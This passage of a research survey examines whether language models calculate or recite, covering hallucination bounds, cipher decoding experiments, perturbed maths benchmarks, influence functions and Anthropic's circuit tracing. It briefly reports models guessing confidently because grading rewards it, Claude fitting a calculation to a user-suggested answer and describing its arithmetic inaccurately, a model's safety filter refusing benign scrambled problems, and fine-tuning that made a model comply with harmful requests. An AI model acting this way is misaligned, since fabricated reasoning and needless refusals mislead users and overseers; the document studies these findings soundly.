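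Models also make mistakes that don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Neither the copying claim nor the frequency claim explains an invented birthday well. The false statement need not appear anywhere in the corpus, and the model produces it because no answer is common there. Critics are still right that the error comes from training a model to predict text. Kalai and Vempala's argument doesn't explain errors on facts that follow rules, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523, or on facts that the corpus repeats. It therefore doesn't explain why BLOOM, the model in the study of rare facts, so often failed when about ten documents supported the answer. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited storage as a cause of errors on repeated facts.

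### Objections to the bound

The bound applies only to calibrated models, so it does not make invention inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never invent anything, but it would predict text very poorly.

The result also depends on how facts are distributed. The simplest version of the 2023 bound assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is wrong for people with regular habits. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern and guess less. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without some such assumption about probabilities, the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough, which would take a few hundred statements for a million people with 365 possible birthdays each. The paper also derives its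 own lower bounds.

Even with the assumption, the 2023 version guarantees nothing for birthdays, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, that comes to more than 80 percentage points. The 2023 version is useful only where false statements outnumber true ones by much more than that, as with claims about who ate what, where and when. The 2025 version avoids this problem by assuming that each question's answer is random and independent of the others.

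The bound is also difficult to check on a real model. Miao and Kearns (2025) note in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which researchers usually cannot observe, so they studied the relationship in a controlled setting.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models discourage it. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers on a 100-question test and has a one-in-four chance of getting each of the other 40 right. If it guesses, it can expect 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. If it declines those 40 questions, it gets 60 right and none wrong. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing scores 70 and declining scores 60. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, guessing would score −20 and declining would still score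 60.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors. Training on checked answers also encourages guessing if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get no reward.

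In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on the four reasoning models. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so it would lower a model's score on an ordinary test. When the scoring rewarded declining and the prompt stated this, the safeguard improved every model's score.

The experiment supports the point about incentives, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they invent answers.

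### Forecasting events after training

Questions about the future are a useful test because the outcome cannot be in any corpus when the model answers. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 30 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 50 per cent 0.25, and a forecast of zero 0.30. The best strategy is therefore to give an honest probability.

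In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people still outperformed AI models on its questions. It projected that AI would overtake its wider community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Results since then have been much closer. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. The data showed no clear difference between the two, which does not prove that they are equal. The newsletter's author works with Preseen, a company that develops AI forecasters.

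An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a field of hundreds, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants earned the most points by keeping their forecasts closest to the eventual outcome for longest. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

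The AI systems read the news as events unfolded rather than relying on memory alone. The start-up Mantic also gives its system data from behind paywalls. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Some developers combine models from several companies and have them debate the answer.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a demonstration by the company FutureSearch. Its system was asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and it read 16 websites within two minutes. After five minutes it put the chance for respiratory infections in the United States at 7 per cent, noting that many viruses cause them, that there is little time for clinical trials and that few people would probably use a daily nasal spray. Nobody can check that forecast for years, but the system had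 to combine several pieces of evidence to produce it.

A defender of the frequency claim could reply that a bot with access to the news can repeat what most experts expect. That would often work well, because averaging many forecasts cancels out individual errors. Hindustan Times does not report whether the winning bot could see betting odds or other entrants' forecasts. If it could, part of its success may have come from other people's judgement. Repeating the consensus would not normally be enough to finish first, but luck may also have helped, since many bots were competing.

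The tournament also covers only about four months, and its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and notes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning.

AI systems have also had trouble with conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts the blogger consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

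## Applying one procedure to common and rare cases

A fixed procedure completely determines the answers to some questions. Anyone who can reverse the words of a sentence can also reverse a string of unrelated words in the same number of steps. A language model that follows the procedure should do equally well on both, while one that relies on what is frequent in its corpus should do better when the task or the answer is common. Kambhampati's disguised block-stacking problems used the same idea but changed all the action names at once, whereas a simple code lets researchers vary one thing at a time.

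A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "Cat" becomes "Fdw". To decode it, the reader moves each letter back three places, wrapping around from A to Z where needed. The procedure is the same for a shift of 12 or 13, and it works on any string of letters.

### Effects of probability in GPT-4

McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks of this kind in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). They predicted that training on next-word prediction would affect performance even where probability should be irrelevant. They expected the models to do better when the task is common on the web, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable text. The table gives some of GPT-4's results. Pig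 Latin, a word game in which "pig" becomes "igpay", has common and rare variants.

| What varied | Task | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

The size of the shift also matters. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, because people use it in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

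Another of their examples has become popular with critics. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Varoquaux (2024), in *Do AIs reason or recite?*, explains the contrast by saying that chatbots are good at reproducing what they have already seen. But a model that recited the familiar conversion would have answered 622.4 both times. The wrong answer is about 7 per cent too low, which looks more like a calculation error.

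Other errors fit the frequency claim better, because GPT-4 gave a more probable text instead of the correct one. When it had to count 29 letters, it answered 30, which is much more common in text. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" in a jumble of words with the word before it, it rewrote the jumble into something closer to an English sentence.

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected mistakes, since a model that is always right can't show an effect of probability. Their figures therefore don't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

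In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues reported a similar effect in arithmetic, where models did better on problems whose numbers were common in the training data. Frequency is hard to separate from difficulty there, because larger numbers tend to be both rarer in text and harder to calculate with. The two are easier to separate in ciphers, because the most common shift, 13, also requires the most counting.

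### What accuracy at each shift reveals

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B decode seven-letter words at all 25 shifts. The prompt included a worked example with one letter per line. The researchers sorted the words into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older model, gave them, ranging from words like "mariner" and "shrines" to nonsense like "xcbrouw".

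Accuracy at each shift should depend on how the model solves the task. A model that executes the rule exactly should score 100 per cent at every shift. A model that relies on memorized examples should do best at 13, and perhaps fairly well at 1 and 3, which are common in tutorials. A model that counts through the alphabet and sometimes makes mistakes should become less accurate as the number of moves rises.

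For a shift of k, the model can move back k places or forward 26 − k places. If it always takes the shorter way, and each move is right with probability p, then a seven-letter word comes out right with probability

p^(7 × min(k, 26 − k))

The table shows what this predicts if p is 99 per cent, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Shift | Exact rule | Slips, always moving back | Slips, taking the shorter way | Memorized examples |
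|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 93% | 93% | fairly high |
| 3 | 100% | 81% | 81% | fairly high |
| 12 | 100% | 43% | 43% | low |
| 13 | 100% | 40% | 40% | highest |
| 25 | 100% | 17% | 93% | low |

GPT-4's results combined several of these patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12, jumped at 13 and recovered towards 25. The recovery suggests that the model often moved letters in whichever direction took fewer steps. The jump at 13 suggests memory, because counting alone would make 13 the hardest shift. Accuracy was also much higher for probable words than for improbable ones. In a statistical analysis, the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of moves each had a separate, significant effect. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

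The mistakes look like slips in a procedure. With a shift of 20, the model should move each letter back 20 places or forward 6. Many of its wrong letters were the ones it would reach by moving back 6, the right distance in the wrong direction. Recalling a partly memorized phrase would probably not produce that error.

Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote one at a time with the word it then gave as its answer, using 100 probable and 100 improbable words at two shifts.

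| Shift | Words | All letters right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Probable | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | Improbable | 21 | 8 |
| 13 | Probable | 16 | 70 |
| 13 | Improbable | 16 | 26 |

The model decoded individual letters about equally well for probable words such as "mariner" and improbable ones such as "xcbrouw". Nearly all of the difference in accuracy arose when it combined the letters into a final answer. If it had written S, T, A, Z, it might answer "STAY". Such changes fixed many probable words that had a wrong letter, but they also introduced errors into 14 of the 21 improbable words that GPT-4 had decoded correctly at a shift of 4. At a shift of 13, the researchers suggest, the model may also have memorized how to go directly from the coded word to the answer, which would help it recover from faulty steps.

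Correcting towards familiar words is sensible for a decoder that makes mistakes. Suppose people send "STAY" 1,000 times as often as "STAZ", and the decoder misreads the final Y as Z once in 100 attempts. When it reads "STAZ", the message is still about ten times as likely to have been "STAY" as "STAZ". A decoder that corrects this way does well on the messages people actually send but badly on a test made of nonsense words.

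But the model is not simply following the rule, since the rule gives no reason to prefer "STAY". It is also doing more than repeating text. There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters, and a system that could only reproduce familiar ones would almost never produce "xcbrouw", yet GPT-4 got 26 of the 100 improbable words right at a shift of 13. The model may well have memorized the alphabet shifted by 13 places, which is on many web pages, but looking up seven letters in turn and joining the results is a procedure that works on new words.

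GPT-4 could also do the arithmetic that decoding required. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, so that decoding meant subtracting the shift from each one, its accuracy was nearly perfect. With letters, it averaged 32 per cent, and it needed to write down the intermediate results to do that well. When the researchers told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as with no worked steps at all, scoring zero for most shifts.

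### Later models and the same ciphers

The effect persisted in o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, tested it on several of the original tasks. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable, and it generated more hidden reasoning text for improbable answers.

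How common a task was mattered much less than before. For example, o1-preview was 99.9 per cent accurate at the rare task of forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100 per cent when using the first letter. Scores that high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, it did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was a probable sentence, but worse at 12 than at 13 when the answer was improbable.

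*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) found a large effect in GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. At a shift of 3, it decoded all of the English texts but only 28 per cent of the nonsense ones. At a shift of 9, the figures were 68 and 32 per cent. The test used only 25 texts of each kind, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorized how common English words look when encrypted. Two of their other results suggest that it had trouble carrying out the procedure. When they asked it to write a table of letter substitutions before its answer, the tables were correct, but at shifts of 6 and 9 the answers were right at most 10 per cent of the time. When they asked for a program, every program produced the correct output. GPT-4o could therefore state the rule in two forms that work equally well for any text but could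 not reliably apply it, a problem that a chatbot running its own code would not have.

The researchers ran only small tests of reasoning models. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, decoded none of the nonsense texts. It often wrote that its result must be wrong because it wasn't English, and kept going until it ran out of tokens. DeepSeek-R1's output included similar doubts about the single nonsense text they gave it, but it decoded the text correctly. It then failed five times to encode the text, each time getting one letter wrong or swapping two letters.

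A larger test came in 2026, when Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, reused the most probable words from Prabhakar and colleagues' experiment. Over all 25 shifts, GPT-4o decoded 79.5 per cent of them. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 98.4 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, which means it missed 10 words out of 625. Even if all ten were at shifts other than 1, 3 and 13, it would still have decoded about 98 per cent of the words at the rarer shifts. So for probable words, the disadvantage of a rare shift had almost disappeared. (With a different prompt, the same model's score fell to about 25 per cent, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format.)

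This test contained no improbable words. Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of probable and improbable answers on a leading model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models still do worse on improbable answers, even by a small margin. The 47 per cent figure for o1-preview is two years old and a poor guide to what current models can do.

### School problems with new names and numbers

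Researchers have also altered familiar mathematics problems while keeping the method of solution. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school word problems from 2021, so models may have trained on its answers. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, which generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. (A later Apple study reported that accuracy collapses on hard logic puzzles, though *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes criticism of its design.)

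The drop is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models without treating the 50 versions of each problem as independent evidence. Only eight had a statistically significant drop. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight.

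The remaining cases had different causes. Phi-2, a small model, no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on patterns from the training data. A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems to compare against. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

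Whatever the size of the drop, a model that solves a renumbered problem has done more than recall the published answer, because the answer has changed. It may still have recognised a familiar type of problem and filled in the new numbers, which is consistent with the copying claim if "pattern" includes templates with slots for numbers.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) took the same 100 problems and changed almost everything except the numbers. The 4,473 tests included paraphrases, misspellings, odd layouts and irrelevant sentences. The stronger of the four models tested, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly handled changes to the wording and layout. This rules out dependence on the exact wording, but a model that had memorized the original answer would still be right, because the answer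 stayed the same.

All four models did badly on two other kinds of change. When contradictory instructions followed the problem, such as an order to disregard it, each model's accuracy fell below 80 per cent of its usual level for at least one strength of conflict. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, the models tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility, as one would expect if they applied a familiar method without checking whether it fits. The failure with contradictory instructions has less to do with frequency, since part of the difficulty is deciding which instruction to obey.

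### Competition problems in scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave the most recent models a harder test of unfamiliar input. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, interleaving two problems word by word, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. For nearly all of these, the prompt explained how to undo the change, so the model had to decode the problem before solving it.

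Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47 per cent for Qwen3-30B and 53 per cent for Nemotron-7B, two much smaller open models. Accuracy also fell by 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this to refusals. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its restrictions.

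The leading models can carry out an unusual procedure on text unlike almost anything in their training data, but their accuracy varies with the form of the procedure. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99 per cent when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid and 65 per cent when it ran up and down the columns. The rule is nearly the same, but the column layout separates neighbouring letters, which breaks up the tokens the model processes.

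The result does not show how models perform when the correct answer is improbable. Each decoded text is an ordinary competition problem that had been public for at least a year. A model that decoded only part of a problem could have guessed the rest, or even recognised the problem and recalled its answer. A model that has to write an improbable string such as "xcbrouw" cannot rely on guessing or recall in this way.

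## Tracing answers to training documents and to steps inside the network

A correct answer alone does not show whether a model calculated it or remembered it. To investigate, researchers can estimate which training documents made the answer more probable and follow some of the steps the network took to produce it.

### Estimating what one document contributed

The surest way to find out whether a document contributed to an answer is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and check whether the answer becomes less probable. Kandpal and colleagues did this once, for many documents together, but testing several million documents separately would take several million training runs.

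An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. It calculates how much the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. The technique comes from statistics, where it dates from the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest network anyone had tried it on before had 300 million. The formula is

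influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the set of model parameters, f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and L is the loss on document x. The symbol ∇ denotes a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. H describes how sharply the average loss over the corpus curves as the parameters change.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last term gives the direction to move the parameters so that the model predicts the document better. The middle term determines how far they would move. If changing a parameter makes the model much worse at predicting the rest of the corpus, a little extra weight on one document will hardly shift that parameter. The first term converts the movement into a change in the answer's log-probability.

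In an invented example, a model has a single parameter. Raising it lowers the document's loss at a rate of 0.2 and raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 0.6, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −0.6 × ¼ × (−0.2) = 0.03. This is positive, so extra weight on the document would make the answer more probable. With a curvature of 40, the influence would be 0.003. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the curvature matrix H has 7 billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

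### Documents behind facts and documents behind calculations

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare recall with calculation in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and worked through 40 calculations step by step. The models got these types of calculation right at least 80 per cent of the time. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both found the slope of a line through two points.

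Ranking the whole corpus for one question would take about as much computing as training the model, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million passages of 512 tokens each. For every question, they searched the 500 most influential passages (the top 0.01 per cent) for the answer.

The researchers found the answer for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. For the calculations, they found the answer to only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. This count was generous because the steps could come from separate passages, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

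The contrast would mean little if the sample did not contain the answers to the calculations. The researchers searched part of it and found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 two-step sums in passages outside the top 500, but a full answer for only one. For the slopes and equations, they found only three intermediate results. The contrast is therefore fairly convincing for the sums but weak for the other two tasks, where the models may have had little to retrieve.

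A second finding doesn't depend on whether the answers were in the sample. A passage that made the answer to one slope question more probable tended to do the same for slope questions with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found such correlations in three of the four combinations of model and task, but none between most pairs of factual questions. The correlation mostly disappeared when they used control questions that looked like the calculations but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation, though, seemed to come from the layout of the written steps.

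The training passages that most influenced answers to the slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. Passages that did so in mathematical notation or computer code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two y-coordinates by the difference between the x-coordinates. Passages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common near the top of the rankings as chance would predict.

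The models did more than copy a template. The slope formula gave them four slots to fill in, but they still had to subtract and divide numbers that no passage supplied. The frequency claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. How often people demonstrate the method could matter a good deal, even though how often an answer occurs seems to matter little for these questions. That would fit GPT-4's better results on common ciphers than on rare ones.

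### Doubts about influence functions

Ruis and colleagues mention that the models might rely on rare passages that contain the answers, which a sample could easily have missed. This would reverse their conclusion, but they think it is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers, especially because the passages they did find were so relevant.

The scores also measure influence on the probability of the whole answer, including its wording, so a passage can rank highly because it sets out its steps in a similar way to the answer. The calculation covers only part of each network and leaves out the text used in post-training. All the questions involved simple mathematics, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on other models.

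Tests of influence functions have had mixed results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful answers mixed with about 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with about 90 per cent of harmful requests, compared with less than 1 per cent after training on harmless answers alone, so the 20 harmful answers were responsible. Yet three versions of the method ranked one of those 20 as the most influential example no more than 7 per cent of the time. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples did so 98 per cent of the time.

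On arithmetic, the same methods matched a problem to training problems of the same type in at least 94 per cent of cases. That task is closer to what Ruis's group used the methods for. Her group also used a different approximation, which it had tested by retraining. Accuracy dropped significantly more when the researchers removed the highest-scoring examples from a fine-tuning set than when they removed the same number at random.

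A stricter test is to train a language model from scratch with and without the relevant text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* with small GPT-2-style models. They removed all sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical construction, confirmed that the model no longer learned it, and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the fact or construction. A high score can come from another feature the sentence shares with the question. The individual passages in Ruis's rankings are therefore less reliable than the overall difference between facts and calculations.

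*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) again uses influence functions, and reports that difficult mathematics examples and easy programming examples can each improve performance in the other subject.

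### Where written reasoning comes from

Researchers who have a model's full training data can edit the data and retrain the model, which gives much firmer evidence than an estimate. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this to find out why models write out their reasoning, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*.

The researchers began with Olmo-3-7B, a base model whose developers publish its training data. It solved 42 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test. They then made every answer start with the same two tokens. The first was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". With no other change, the model solved 78 per cent. A version that had gone through reinforcement learning on checked answers solved 75 per cent. Starting Qwen3-14B's answers with "Alright" and a comma raised its score from 72 to 87 per cent.

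The answers that began with "Okay" were longer, but length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because some other openings made answers about twice as long but lowered the score.

Much of the effect of reinforcement learning was to make the useful opening more likely. In Olmo, its probability rose from 14 to 65 per cent. Given the same preceding text, the model's predictions before and after reinforcement learning differed mainly at the first two tokens. This fits the description of training on checked answers as making a base model's successful attempts more frequent.

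Olmo's mid-training data is selected text used late in pretraining, and 83 per cent of its synthetic reasoning traces (machine-generated worked solutions) begin with "okay". To test whether this was the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and trained the model again.

| First word of the answer | Mid-training data | MATH-500 score |
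|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Original | 2.4% |
| Chicken | "Okay" replaced with "chicken" | 37.2% |
| Okay | "Okay" replaced with "chicken" | 38.3% |

In one example, a model trained on the original data responded to the word "Chicken" by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data solved the problem it was given, and it still used "chicken" for the bird or the food in other contexts. "Okay" still worked after the edit, possibly because it had already helped before mid-training, but the model almost never produced it unprompted.

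The researchers also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, in the training text. A model trained on the edited text scored 17 per cent when told to "Think duck duck goose", compared with 6 per cent without the edit. "Think step by step" scored 15 per cent. An instruction to reason can therefore work because of the texts its words appeared in, regardless of what the words mean.

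The way a model words its reasoning, including remarks about double-checking, comes largely from associations in the training data, which supports the critics on this one point. Phrases about checking appeared in 97 per cent of Olmo's answers that began with "Okay" and in 5 per cent of those that began with "To".

This doesn't show that the solutions are copies. The opening is the same for every problem, so it cannot supply the answer to any of them. It makes the model more likely to use a method that often succeeds, but the experiment does not show how the model then reaches its results. The test problems have also been public since 2021, so some may have been in the training data.

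The researchers found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B. They also studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Commercial reasoning models go through longer post-training, which may add abilities that no opening word can bring out.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company released this small commercial model in October 2024.

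A single neuron in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network with 30 million *features*, units that are active only occasionally and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, produces a diagram of which features activate which others for a given prompt. Because the diagram describes the substitute network, the researchers check it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in Claude itself.

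One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for the word "capital" to activate others that make "Austin" more probable. Claude could have given the same answer by memorizing the whole sentence, or just the association between the two cities.

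To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but Claude answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals.

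An association between Dallas and Austin could not by itself produce "Sacramento", so the state must be a step in the calculation. The diagram also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, as one would expect if the model had also learned that the two names often occur together. Both routes contribute to the answer. Each step of the route through Texas is still the recall of a fact, so a critic can reasonably describe the result as two memories joined together. But the model used the state to find the capital, and it gave the correct capital when the researchers replaced Texas with another state.

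The same method revealed a kind of planning in verse. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording in the middle of the line changed to lead towards "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated a word they had chosen at the line break, and the next line ended with it 70 per cent of the time. They found signs of planning in only about half the poems they examined. Even so, "the most probable next word" is a poor description of a process in which one word depends on another that the model has not yet written.

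### Two routes to 36 + 59

The diagram of how Claude computes 36 + 59 shows two routes running in parallel. This method takes less capacity than memorizing every sum of two-digit numbers, although even a small network could do that, since there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other route deals only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two routes produce 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

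The second route does rely on memorization, since the model has learned the addition table for single digits. But that table, which covers only 100 pairs of digits, gives the last digit of every sum, including sums that never appear in the training data.

Claude also uses this table in texts that contain no explicit sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. If Claude had memorized the reference, changing its addition features should not have changed the year.

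When the researchers asked Claude how it had arrived at 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People learn this method at school, but the diagram contains no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition from the explanations in its training data but learns to add through a separate process, so the two need not match. The criticism that models only repeat what is frequent in their training data therefore fits Claude's explanation of the sum better than its calculation. Because the two can differ, a model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence for or against that criticism.

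A model can also write steps to fit an answer it already has. In another test, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt suggested that the result was 4. Claude could not calculate the cosine, so it wrote 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 or 5 moved Claude's answer for the cosine away from 0.8. Claude could calculate the square root of 64, and it found 8 whatever result the prompt suggested.

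The researchers estimate that the method gives them a satisfying explanation for "about a quarter" of the prompts they have tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even their diagrams capture only a small part of what the network does. The substitute network does not perfectly reproduce Claude's activity. It also leaves out what determines which earlier words the model draws on, so it can't show why Claude used the suggested answer at all. The examples show that a language model can calculate in these ways, but not how often it does. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameters.

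### A network that learned a complete method

Researchers have worked out the whole calculation in a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network language models are based on) to add numbers modulo 113, that is, to add them and keep the remainder after division by 113. A clock does the same with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

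There are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Memorized sums don't help with new pairs. Giving the most common answer doesn't help either, because every answer is correct for exactly 113 of the pairs.

The network solves the problem by turning numbers into positions on a circle. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency

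w = 2πk ÷ 113

where k is a whole number. On the circle for k = 14, each increase of 1 in a number moves its position by 14/113 of a full turn. The network stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle, which together fix its position. It then combines the angles of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

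Finally, it compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c. An answer's score is the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over all the circles. The cosine is 1 when the two angles match, so the correct answer always gets the highest score.

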